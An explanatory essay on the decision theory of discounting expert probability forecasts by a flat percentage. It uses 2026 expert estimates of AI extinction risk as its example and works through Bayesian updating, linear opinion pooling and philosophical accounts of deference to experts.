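# Is discounting an expert forecast by a flat percentage a coherent way to reason?

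## What it means to say the experts may be only half right

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Most people who read that had no way to check it. A common response is to reason that experts get things wrong, take off half, and see whether the remaining 5% is still enough to act on. Multiplying every forecast by the same fixed share is a *flat discount*. People apply it to economists and epidemiologists as readily as to AI researchers, and anyone can do it in their head. Whether it is sound depends on what the discount represents and what sort of mistake the experts are likely to be making.

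Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September after three years of work there and at OpenAI on the first, largest stage of training AI models. Coxon's resignation post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). In a further post, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but called the risk from present systems low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).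 PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within two days Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Insiders had traded such figures for years under the nickname *p(doom)*, a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many of the figures also come without a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) collect several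 of them, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two quite different ones from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

| Who | What happens | By when | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | within 20 years | 10% | Bensinger and colleagues |
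| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | "the existential threat" | no date | over 50% | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton, more recently | AI causes human extinction | no date | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | a catastrophic outcome | no date | 10–25% | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development | human extinction | no date | over 95% | Shendruk |
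| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | existential catastrophe | no date | 99.99% | Axios |
| Extinction-risk specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | 4.75% | Shendruk |

A flat discount leaves the relative spread between these forecasts unchanged. Halving every figure puts Yampolskiy near 50% and the tournament specialists near 2.4%, still a factor of about twenty apart. The listener therefore has to choose whose forecast to discount first, and that is a bigger decision than how much to discount it. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is giving "their gut feeling".

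### The argument in four steps

Take a simplified version of Hubinger's forecast, in which an expert states a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. The "even if they are only half right" argument then runs:

1. **The report.** An expert puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10%.
2. **The discount.** The expert may be only half right, so a sensible listener's own probability is 5%.
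3. **The action threshold.** A certain precaution is worth its cost whenever that probability is above, say, 2%.
4. **The conclusion.** The precaution is worth taking.

If *r* is the reported forecast, *d* the share of it the listener keeps and *t* the threshold, the argument is that *d* × *r* > *t*, here 0.5 × 10% > 2%. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

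The premise that states what the experts forecast looks safe, but it is easy to get wrong. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's sentence accurately, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. This mixes up Hubinger's ten years, which end in 2036, with Coxon's "end of the decade". A forecast may also be conditional. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it without better alignment. To get an overall probability from that, a listener has to multiply by the chance that people build it that way. Maxwell adds "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's 10%, which would make that figure conditional too, though Hubinger's own sentence contains no such clause. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" in an interview that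 year but argued that people become more likely to rally against it as it rises.

The same column contains the best-known public form of the threshold premise. It was prompted by Amodei's complaint that everyone assumes AI's optimists and pessimists are exaggerating and nobody asks "what if they're right?" The column cites Amodei's 10–25% and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, followed by the question "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" Halving the odds doesn't change the answer. Nobody would board at 5% either, because a passenger's threshold is a tiny fraction of 1%.

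The plane comparison is slightly unfair, though, because people lose little by staying on the ground. An action threshold is the probability above which a particular precaution is worth taking, so it differs between precautions. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 200 units of whatever people care about, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it uses up 1. The precaution breaks even at a probability of 1/200, or 0.5%. If it would work only one time in four, it breaks even at 2%. If it also uses up ten times as much, the threshold is 20%, and neither the expert's 10% nor the listener's 5% is enough. Funding more safety research and halting AI development worldwide therefore have very different thresholds, and someone can consistently accept the half-right argument for the research and reject it for the halt.

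For cheap precautions against extinction, the threshold premise has wide support, including from people who distrust the forecasts. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but estimates that lowering the probability by even 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such numbers, agree that a 10% chance over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society. The philosopher Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, requires only that the risk be non-negligible. When other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, Chappell finds it hard to tell whether they think the probability is negligible or think a non-negligible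 probability is safe to ignore. In terms of the four steps, the first view is a disagreement about the report or the discount, and the second is a disagreement about the threshold. More evidence about AI could settle the first disagreement but not the second.

### The discount premise and the words it needs

The discount is the unusual premise because it turns one person's probability into another's. A person's *credence* in something is their degree of belief in it, written as a probability between 0 and 1, so 0.05 and 5% are the same credence. Their *prior* is their credence before they learn some piece of news, and their *posterior* is their credence afterward. Bayes' rule relates the two.

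Suppose a listener starts with a prior of 2% for the catastrophe and thinks the expert would issue this warning in 60% of the cases where catastrophe is coming and in 20% of the cases where it is not. In 10,000 such cases, catastrophe is coming in 200, and the expert warns in 120 of those. The expert also warns in 1,960 of the other 9,800. So 120 of the 2,080 warnings are true, and the listener's posterior is 120/2,080, or about 5.8%. A second listener with the same opinion of the expert but a prior of 0.1% ends up at about 0.3%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the first has kept 58% of the expert's 10% figure and the second has kept 3%.

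Credences are *coherent* when they obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule for new evidence. One rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. An expert who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance therefore gives its absence 90%. A listener who halves both numbers gets 5% and 45%, which add up to only 50%. The listener can stay coherent by halving the 10% and raising the 90% to 95%, but this assumes that the expert's forecast of catastrophe is too high rather than too low, and the listener needs a reason for assuming that.

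According to Axios, many readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because it came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and a forecast made to sell something should be discounted. But Coxon claimed the opposite about the same people, that executives and senior researchers tone down their public statements to sound sensible and express more fear in private. If Coxon is right, listeners should raise the published numbers, and neither motive is a reason to choose one half as the discount.

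A track record could justify a flat discount. A forecaster is *calibrated* when stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 20 of 200 events given a 10% chance should happen. If only 10 did, halving the forecaster's next 10% would be an ordinary correction. Forecasts of extinction have no such track record, which is one reason Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign attached.

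In practice, listeners seem to reach their discounts more loosely than this. *Deference* means adopting the expert's credence as one's own, so that 10% stays 10%. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter described partly choosing to "defer at a discount" instead. The commenter found the arguments of people who know a great deal about AI fairly persuasive and settled on a middling probability, lower than theirs. The commenter then lowered it again, to somewhere near 5%, because of worries about those people's social world, chiefly in the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues may push one another towards high estimates.

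The commenter objected that if listeners are known to mark experts down, an expert who wants them to end up at 10% has a reason to say 20%. Another participant doubted that experts were doing this, but suspected that 5% is just what people say when they mean they can't rule something out, and asked why they say 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000. The same question applies to anyone who halves an expert's forecast. The estimates people might reasonably give span several orders of magnitude, and halving changes an estimate by less than a third of one. A listener who halves 10% to get 5% has in effect accepted the expert's order of magnitude.

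### Five things "half right" can mean

So far "half right" has meant that the true probability is half the stated one. The phrase has at least four other ordinary meanings, and they lead to different answers when applied to the expert's forecast of 10% within ten years.

| What the listener means by "half right" | Chance of the catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| The probability is half of what the expert says | 5% |
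| There is an even chance that the expert's whole model is right | 5%, plus half of whatever the chance is if the model is wrong |
| The damage will be half as large | 10%, for a lesser catastrophe |
| Everything will happen at half the pace | the expert's own figure for the first five years, which could be 0% or 5% or more |
| Half of the expert's supporting claims are true | near 0% if the argument needs them all, about 5% if each is a separate route to catastrophe |

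Two listeners who would both naturally say the expert is half right can still disagree about whether to take the precaution with a 2% threshold. The one who halves the expert's probability will take it, but the one who thinks half the steps in the expert's reasoning are wrong will not.

A listener might think the expert's model of the world has an even chance of being right. If the model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and *q* is the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong, the listener's credence is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × *q*. This equals 5% only when *q* is zero, so halving the forecast is correct only if there is no chance of catastrophe when the model is wrong. If *q* is 1%, the listener's credence is 5.5%. If *q* is 20%, because the expert has overlooked some danger, it is 15%, which is higher than the expert's own forecast.

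The experts could be half right in the sense that the damage would be half what they forecast. For someone who counts expected deaths, this is equivalent to halving the probability. A 10% chance of four billion deaths and a 5% chance of eight billion both give 400 million expected deaths. But with half as much at stake, the precaution breaks even at a probability of 4% instead of 2%, which the undiscounted 10% still exceeds. The equivalence fails for extinction for anyone who cares about later generations, because the death of half of humanity would leave billions of survivors and a future. This reading suits forecasts of quantities better. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Calling that half right would most naturally mean that AI will eliminate a quarter of them.

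One way the experts could be half right is that events unfold as they predict, but at half the speed. What an expert expected by year five then happens by year ten, so the ten-year probability becomes the expert's five-year probability. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is a 5.1% risk over five (the chance of getting through five years is the square root of 90%, or 94.9%), so this reading gives nearly the same answer as halving the forecast. But if the expert sees no danger until a superintelligence exists, and expects one in year six at the earliest, the ten-year risk drops to zero. The risk by year twenty is still the full 10%, because the slower pace delays the danger without reducing it.

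"Half right" could mean that half of the expert's claims are true. Suppose the expert has four supporting claims, and two are false. If disaster requires all four to be true (AI will become superhuman, it will have goals of its own, the goals will clash with ours, and nobody will manage to stop it), one false claim is enough to defeat the argument. The probability then falls to whatever other routes to disaster contribute, which may be next to nothing. If the claims instead describe four independent and equally likely ways for things to go wrong, together giving the expert's 10%, each has a probability of about 2.6%, and removing two leaves 5.1%. People who argue about AI risk disagree over which structure fits. In the same online discussion where the commenter described deferring at a discount, one participant complained that others assumed by default that the argument for danger was a set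 of separate routes, when they would have to examine the problem to establish its structure.

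## The view that a discount is Bayes' rule in short form

Someone who halves an expert's forecast can defend the habit as a rough version of Bayes' rule. A forecast from a fallible source is evidence that should move a listener part of the way towards what the source reports, and multiplying by one half is a quick substitute for calculating how far. This is the best argument for flat discounting, and it has mathematical support. But under the same mathematics, the substitute gives the right answer only if the listener believes something much more specific than that experts make mistakes.

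### The expert as an experiment

The idea that a forecast is a kind of data goes back to the decision analyst Peter Morris, whose *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) offered the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. On this theory, consulting an expert is like performing an experiment, because the person asking doesn't know the result in advance and has to work out what it indicates. Morris later added, as Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts*, that a forecast of 10% summarises what the expert knows, while for the listener the fact that this expert said 10% is a new piece of information.

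Valsecchi describes how the listener should process it. Imagine that an honest clairvoyant announces that the catastrophe will happen. How likely would the expert have been to say 10% in that case? Then imagine that the clairvoyant announces the opposite, and ask again. If *p* is the listener's prior and *L*(yes) and *L*(no) are the two answers, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = *p* × *L*(yes) / [*p* × *L*(yes) + (1 − *p*) × *L*(no)]

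The two answers make up the listener's model of the expert. The answers will be far apart if the listener thinks the expert is very good, and the listener's credence will then move a long way. If the listener thinks the expert knows nothing, the answers will be equal and the posterior will equal the prior.

A listener who has lost all faith in an expert should go back to whatever they believed before hearing the forecast, which might be 1% or 30%. But if they apply a larger and larger flat discount as their trust falls, they end up at zero, so a forecast they consider worthless leaves them certain that the event won't happen.

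The full calculation is difficult because the listener needs an opinion about how likely the expert was to say 10%, or 7%, or 12%, both in a world heading for catastrophe and in one that isn't. Pettigrew and Weisberg say in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that the orthodox Bayesian response is to treat the reported opinion as evidence, but they accept that this sometimes isn't feasible. They look for a simpler rule that gives the same results, as does the defender of flat discounts.

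### A rule that needs only the average

The statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish found a rule that needs far less information. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, considered a listener who can't say how likely each possible report is but can say what report to expect on average. Write *m* for that average, *q* for the number the expert actually reports and *w* for a constant weight. For one expert and one event, the listener's new credence must then be

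posterior = *p* + *w*(*q* − *m*)

The listener's estimate moves in proportion to the surprise, the gap between the expert's forecast and the forecast the listener expected. Someone with a 1% prior who expected to hear 4%, and who gives the expert a weight of 0.2, goes from 1% to 2.2% on hearing 10%. The listener in the earlier worked example, who went from 2% to 5.8%, also fits the formula. If the absence of a warning counts as a report of 0%, that listener expected to hear about 2.1% on average and gave the expert a weight of about 0.48.

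The formula follows from a consistency condition. Before hearing the expert, a listener's credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Otherwise they could predict their own change of mind. Someone at 1% who expects the expert to move them to 3% on average should already be at 3%. Since the listener has specified only the average report, Genest and Schervish require the condition to hold for every probability distribution over reports with that average.

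Only a straight-line formula satisfies that requirement whatever reports the listener expects. If the prior is 1% and the average report is 4%, the line must pass through the point where a report of 4% produces a credence of 1%, because a listener who is sure the expert will say 4% must still be at 1% after hearing it. If the listener instead expects either 0% or 8% with equal probability, their credences after those two reports must average 1%. If they expect 0% nine times out of ten and 40% otherwise, their credences after those reports must average 1% when weighted nine to one.

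The weight also has limits, because credences can't go below 0 or above 1. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, restate the theorem in modern notation and note that this confines *w* to a finite interval. The most extreme reports set its ends. With a prior of 1% and an expected report of 4%, a report of 0% would produce a negative credence if *w* were above 0.25, and a report of 100% would do so if *w* were below about −0.01. (With a negative weight, a higher report from the expert lowers the listener's credence.) Whenever the listener expects the expert's report to be higher than their own prior, the largest possible weight is *p*/*m*.

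The table shows what this means for four people who all start at 1% and all hear the expert say 10%.

| Report the listener expected on average | Largest possible weight | Credence at that weight | Credence at half that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 4% | 0.25 | 2.5% | 1.75% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

These people had the same prior and heard the same forecast, but the precaution with a 2% threshold is worth taking for only some of them because they had expected to hear different figures. People who discount forecasts rarely mention what they expected. Someone who had followed Hubinger's field for years probably expected a figure near 10% and should hardly change their estimate. Hubinger was also replying to posts that had already spread widely, and a reassuring reply would probably have spread less. A listener who knows about this selection effect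 should expect any forecast that reaches them to be high.

Economists and statisticians still build on the 1985 result. Masuda and Irie list applications to inflation, oil prices, property prices and public health. Researchers in these fields can estimate the weights from past data and let them vary, instead of applying the same discount to every forecast. In *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026), for example, the weight on each of an expert's forecasts depends on the outcome, because the researchers expect the expert's low-end forecast to be most useful when the outcome is low.

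### When halving is coherent

Suppose a listener always keeps the same share *k* of whatever the expert reports, so that the posterior is *kq*. Averaged over all the reports the expert might make, the posterior is *k* times the average report, or *km*. The consistency condition says that this average must equal the prior, so *km* = *p*, and therefore

*k* = *p*/*m*

This derivation applies to anyone who obeys the rules of probability and keeps a fixed share of the forecast, even without the straight-line theorem. The listener's prior and expected report fix that share, so the listener can't choose it as a general measure of how much experts deserve trust. The share is also the largest weight in the table. Given what they expected to hear, people who halve a forecast let it move them as far as the formula allows, though they think of themselves as cautious.

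Halving is therefore coherent only for someone who expected the expert's number to be twice their own prior. If the expert says 10%, a listener who started at 5% and expected 10% stays at 5%, because the report matched their expectation. A listener who started at 1% and expected 2% goes up to 5%, because the report was higher than expected. A listener who started at 10% and expected 20% comes down to 5%, because the report was lower than expected. All three would say they had halved the expert's number, but the forecast gave only one of them a reason to worry more.

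The condition is harder to meet for someone who halves everyone's forecasts. A listener with a 5% prior who halves both Hubinger's and Yudkowsky's figures must have expected each of them to say 10% on average. Anyone who knows Yudkowsky's work would have expected something closer to 95% from him, and would then keep about one nineteenth of his figure. A listener who expected a forecaster to agree with them would keep the whole figure. So a listener can't coherently apply one discount to every expert unless they expected the same average report from all of them.

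Halving the expert's number gives the same result as averaging it with zero, but that zero can't be the listener's prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor, so a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the expert says. In Genest and Schervish's formula, the largest possible weight *p*/*m* is then zero as well. Anyone who ends up at 5% must have started with a prior above zero.

A listener should sometimes expect an expert's forecast to be double the listener's own prior. If the listener knows that an expert always reports twice the probability the evidence supports, halving the report gives exactly the right answer. Masuda and Irie also point out that the event the expert forecasts need not be the event the listener cares about. An expert might report the chance of "doom" in the broad sense while the listener wants the chance of extinction. If the listener thinks that half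 of all such disasters would be extinctions, however likely disaster is, halving the expert's number is the correct conversion.

### What halving does to other forecasts

A rule for responding to an expert has to cover every forecast the expert might give, so one can test it on forecasts other than 10%. Masuda and Irie credit the statisticians West and Crosse with a version of the formula that makes this easy. If the expert's forecast is *q*, the posterior is *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*), where *a* is the listener's credence after the expert calls the event certain and *b* is their credence after the expert calls it impossible. For someone who halves the expert's forecasts, *a* is 50% and *b* is zero.

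So an expert who is certain of disaster can never move this listener past 50%, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% brings them to just under that. An expert who says that disaster is impossible gets their complete agreement. If the listener explains the discount by saying that experts are fallible, they should doubt the reassurance too, because fallible people also miss things. And since no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero, a single confident sceptic would leave the listener at zero permanently. The discount would be justified for a forecaster who reliably doubles the right number, since twice zero is zero and nobody can report more than 100%.

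The result of halving also depends on how the expert phrases the forecast. An expert who gives disaster a 10% chance could equally give survival a 90% chance. A listener who halves the stated number gets a 5% chance of disaster from the first forecast and 55% from the second. Genest and Schervish's formula gives the same chance of disaster for either phrasing, because a listener with a 5% prior for disaster who expected to hear 10% also has a 95% prior for survival and expected to hear 90%.

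Halving the chance of survival can be coherent for a listener who expected the expert to put it at 90% and whose own prior was 45%. Such a listener thinks the experts are far too complacent. Choosing which probability to halve therefore means deciding which way the experts are wrong, and the phrase "half right" doesn't help with that.

A natural fix is to shrink the expert's number towards the listener's prior rather than towards zero. With a prior of 1% and a weight of one half, a 10% forecast becomes 5.5%. Halving gives 5%, which is close, but the difference matters for low forecasts. If the expert says 0.1%, shrinking towards the prior gives 0.55% and halving gives 0.05%. A precaution that breaks even at 0.5%, like the cheapest one in the earlier example, is worth taking at 0.55% but not at 0.05%.

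The difference is larger for quantities that are normally well above zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines a way of combining forecasts that weights each expert's departure from a prior, and gives a historical average growth rate of 3% as an example of a prior. If an economist forecasts 5%, a listener who gives half weight to the departure expects 4%, while one who halves the forecast itself expects 2.5%. That is lower than both the forecast and the historical average, and nothing the economist said supports it.

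The halfway point depends on the scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also describes a version that averages the logarithms of the *odds*, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 1% prior is odds of 1 to 99 and a 10% forecast is odds of 1 to 9, so with equal weights this version gives about 3.2% instead of 5.5%. People who think about small probabilities in orders of magnitude may find 3.2% the more natural midpoint.

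Some Bayesian rules do multiply the expert's probability by another number. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that, for a continuous quantity, a listener should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own prior probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Applied to a yes-or-no event, this rule combines a 1% prior with a 10% forecast to give 0.11%, which is lower than either. The rule treats any forecast under 50% as evidence against the event, so it suits an expert whose forecast reflects only new evidence from an even starting point. An expert who says 10% about human extinction has usually started much lower than 50%, so for the listener with the 1% prior, the 10% is evidence *for* extinction. French's *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) also suggests that nobody can usefully define calibration independently of the person who receives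 the forecast.

### What the weight measures

If a flat discount won't do, a listener might still move halfway from their own view towards the expert's. The philosopher Jan-Willem Romeijn examines what that policy assumes in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (2020). He imagines Raquel, who hears the credence of Quassim, whom she regards as her equal, and adopts a weighted average of his credence and her own. Romeijn shows that this is a Bayesian update only if Raquel expected Quassim's credence to equal her own on average. In Genest and Schervish's terms, *m* must equal *p*. If she had expected him to have a higher credence, she should have raised her own before he spoke.

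Romeijn then asks what the weight means. On the simplest reading, the weight is the probability that the expert's opinion is correct, which is closest to "there's a 50% chance the expert is right". But it is unclear what would make a forecast of 10% correct, because the catastrophe will either happen or not. The chance that an expert's *model* is right is easier to make sense of. On another reading, the weight is the slope of the line that best predicts the outcome from the expert's reports. This is mathematically accurate, but Romeijn objects that a slope is not something people believe about one another.

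Romeijn's own proposal is that the weight measures how well the expert tells true from false. Suppose the expert has little doubt and is going to say either that the catastrophe will happen or that it won't. The listener answers two questions:

1. If the catastrophe is really coming, how likely is the expert to say that it isn't?
2. If it isn't coming, how likely is the expert to say that it is?

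The weight is 1 minus the sum of the two answers, so someone who answers 20% and 30% gives the expert a weight of one half. The match is exact only if the listener expects the expert's opinions to be close to 0% or 100%. If the listener instead expects them to be spread evenly on each side of the listener's own opinion, the same calculation gives half the weight.

The two questions are useful because people can answer them, and the answers show how strange halfway averaging is for rare events. Suppose a listener has a 1% prior and thinks that a confident expert would miss a real catastrophe 10% of the time and raise a false alarm 40% of the time when none is coming. The expert would then warn 50 percentage points more often when a catastrophe is coming, so the listener might move halfway towards the expert, from 1% to 50.5%. But out of 10,000 such cases, a catastrophe is coming in 100, and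 the expert warns in 90 of those and in 3,960 of the other 9,900. A confident warning is therefore true in 90 cases out of 4,050, so the listener's credence should rise only to 2.2%.

The mistake is in the expected report, *m*. This listener thinks the expert will warn about 40% of the time, so *m* is about 40%, not 1%, and Romeijn's condition for averaging fails. If the same expert unexpectedly said 10%, the listener's credence should *fall*, to about 0.4%. A 1% prior is consistent with a weight of one half only if the listener believes the expert would miss about half of all real catastrophes and raise a false alarm only about once in 200 cases. Such an expert would be complacent, the opposite of what people usually have in mind when they mark down a warning.

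The same test gives an even odder result for flat halving. If the prior is 1% and the expected report is 2%, a listener who halves the forecast must think that a confident expert would never miss a catastrophe and would raise a false alarm in about one of every 99 cases without one. By this measure, the listener regards the expert as almost perfect, although half of the warnings would still be false because catastrophes are so rare.

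All of these rules also assume that the expert is honest. Valsecchi contrasts them with work in game theory, where the expert may want the listener to do something. In Crawford and Sobel's standard 1982 model, when the expert's interests differ from the listener's, the listener can learn at most which of a few ranges the truth lies in. If forecasts of catastrophe are like that, 10% means something like "high", and halving it to get 5% treats it as more precise than it is.

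The commenter who described deferring at a discount pointed out that a known discount also gives experts a reason to change what they say. Suppose listeners have a prior of 5%, expect to hear 10%, and halve it. If experts learn of this and double their numbers, listeners who notice will expect to hear 20% and should keep a quarter of the forecast instead of half. If they still halve it, they will end up at 10%, which is what the experts wanted them to believe.

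## The view that an expert's number should be taken whole or unpacked

Instead of applying a fixed discount, a listener could defer, taking the expert's 10% as their own. Many philosophers consider this the natural response to anyone who knows more. As a compromise, the listener could *unpack* the forecast, keeping their own starting probability and adopting only the expert's reading of the evidence. Neither policy allows a fixed percentage discount, and the two can give very different answers on the same forecast.

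### Who counts as an expert

In 1988 the philosopher Haim Gaifman defined an expert by the effect on the listener. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, quotes the definition: merely knowing an expert's probability "will make the agent adopt it as his subjective probability". In symbols,

P(catastrophe | the expert says *x*) = *x*, for every *x* the expert might say.

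A listener who defers to an expert must be ready to move to 99.99% on hearing 99.99%, and to 0.1% on hearing 0.1%. The listener's prior must also already equal the report they expect on average, as in Romeijn's case of Raquel and Quassim.

Roussos accepts that real experts are not perfectly calibrated but defends treating them as if they were, because listeners usually don't know whether the experts' forecasts are too high or too low. This also counts against halving a forecast, which assumes that it is too high.

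In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) distinguishes deferring to an expert's information from deferring to the expert's judgment, meaning how the expert forms opinions from that information. A drunk weather forecaster may have plenty of information but poor judgment, while a sober one with excellent judgment may not know something the listener knows. In Elga's example, the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if told about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a *guru*, and keeps the word *expert* for cases where the listener has nothing to add.

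Suppose the expert gave the 10% forecast last month, and this week governments signed a binding agreement to stop training larger AI models. The listener should ask what the expert would say now. If the answer is 3%, the listener has cut the forecast by 70% without doubting the expert. By the same reasoning, news that a laboratory had lost control of a model would have raised the forecast.

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, even towards a good forecaster, and listeners may also be wrong about who the good advisors are. If a good forecaster is confident of snow, Elga will expect snow, but if the same forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, Elga will conclude that the forecaster is crazy. Elga's discount therefore depends on the forecast, with nothing taken off for snow and nearly everything for eggplants, whereas a flat discount would take the same percentage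 off both.

Elga argues that a listener should give equal weight to their own opinion and that of an advisor whose judgment is as good as theirs. In one example, two friends watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them were 70% confident of being right in each dispute, that friend would eventually be almost certain of being the better judge, without anyone having checked the results. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that each friend should be 50% confident of being right when they disagree. The same argument counts against trusting one's own view of AI risk over an equally good judge's merely because it is one's own.

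A sceptic might resist an expert's number because it seems absurd. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can surely trust their own sum. Elga agrees, because before doing the arithmetic that friend would have said they were probably right if the other answer seemed insane. But if the second friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been wrong in half of their many such disputes, they should give the two answers equal weight. Sceptics and worried AI researchers often find each other's numbers absurd, but they have no history of settled disputes about extinction from which to judge how reliable that reaction is.

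### Letting the expert decide

It is impossible to defer, in Gaifman's sense, to an expert who might doubt that she is the expert. Suppose a listener wants to defer to whichever of two researchers is the better forecaster, and one of them says there is a 70% chance that she is. Given that she is the better forecaster, the listener must be 100% sure that she is. But Gaifman's definition requires the listener to adopt all her opinions, including that the chance is only 70%.

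Ned Hall, David Lewis and others proposed a repair, which is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that this principle is too weak. They describe an expert who always gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. A listener who gives each possibility 50% can satisfy the repaired principle while knowing that this expert would lose every bet on the question.

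Dorst and colleagues propose defining deference by decisions. A listener defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than their own. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert applies their probabilities to the listener's goals, so the listener trusts the expert about the facts but not about what matters. Listeners can also defer only on certain questions, as most people do when they trust a weather forecaster about the weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

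Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a rule about estimates. If the listener learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least *t*, the listener's own estimate must be at least *t*, and the same holds for "at most". The preference is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure.

Halving fails this test. Suppose the highest probability the expert might ever report is 40%. A listener who learns that the forecast is at least 40% then knows that it is exactly 40%, and the rule requires their own probability to be at least 40%, but halving puts it at 20%. There must therefore be some decision that the halver would rather make themselves than leave to the expert. With the earlier 10% forecast, for example, the expert would take a precaution that breaks even at 7%, but the halver,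 at 5%, would think that a mistake.

Halving an expert's 10% forecast changes what the listener does only when the threshold for acting lies between 5% and 10%. In that range, the listener is claiming to be more accurate than the expert and should be able to explain why.

### Two experts at once

Deference becomes harder when there are several experts. Bayesian statisticians sometimes define an expert as someone who shares the listener's view of the world but knows more, so that the listener would adopt this person's opinion. Suppose two researchers both meet that definition, and one says 10% while the other says 30%. The listener can't adopt both numbers, and averaging them, whether to 20% or with some other weighting, is inconsistent with deferring to each researcher.

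In an extreme case, either expert could learn that catastrophe is impossible. If the first expert learns this and says 0%, the listener must also go to 0%, whatever the second expert says. If the second expert's forecast is above 0%, an average that gives it any weight will be too, so the second expert's weight must be zero. By the same reasoning, the first expert's weight must also be zero.

The problem doesn't depend on certainty. Suppose a listener plans to take the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they have heard only the first expert, who says 10%, their own probability must be 10%, because they defer to that expert. By the consistency condition, they must then expect the midpoint to be 10% on average, so they must also expect the second expert to say 10% on average. The same holds if they hear the second expert first. Each expert's forecast would therefore have to equal the other's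 plus some unpredictable variation. Each expert's forecasts would then vary more than the other's, which is impossible unless the variation is zero and the experts always say the same thing.

Fixed weights can work if some of them are negative. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two equally well-informed experts' forecasts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If any formula with fixed weights is coherent, it must give each expert a weight of 1/(1 + *ρ*), and the listener's prior gets whatever is needed to make the total 1. For a listener with a 1% prior who hears both experts say 10%, the results are:

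| Correlation between the experts | Weight on each expert | Weight on the listener's prior | Listener's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |

Two experts who agree on 10% can therefore justify a credence above 10%, because each has evidence that the other lacks. In that case, averaging their forecasts gives too low a number, and halving the average lowers it further. If one expert knows much more than the other, the negative weight can fall on the less informed expert instead of on the prior. How much evidence experts share is a separate question, and AI forecasters may share most of theirs.

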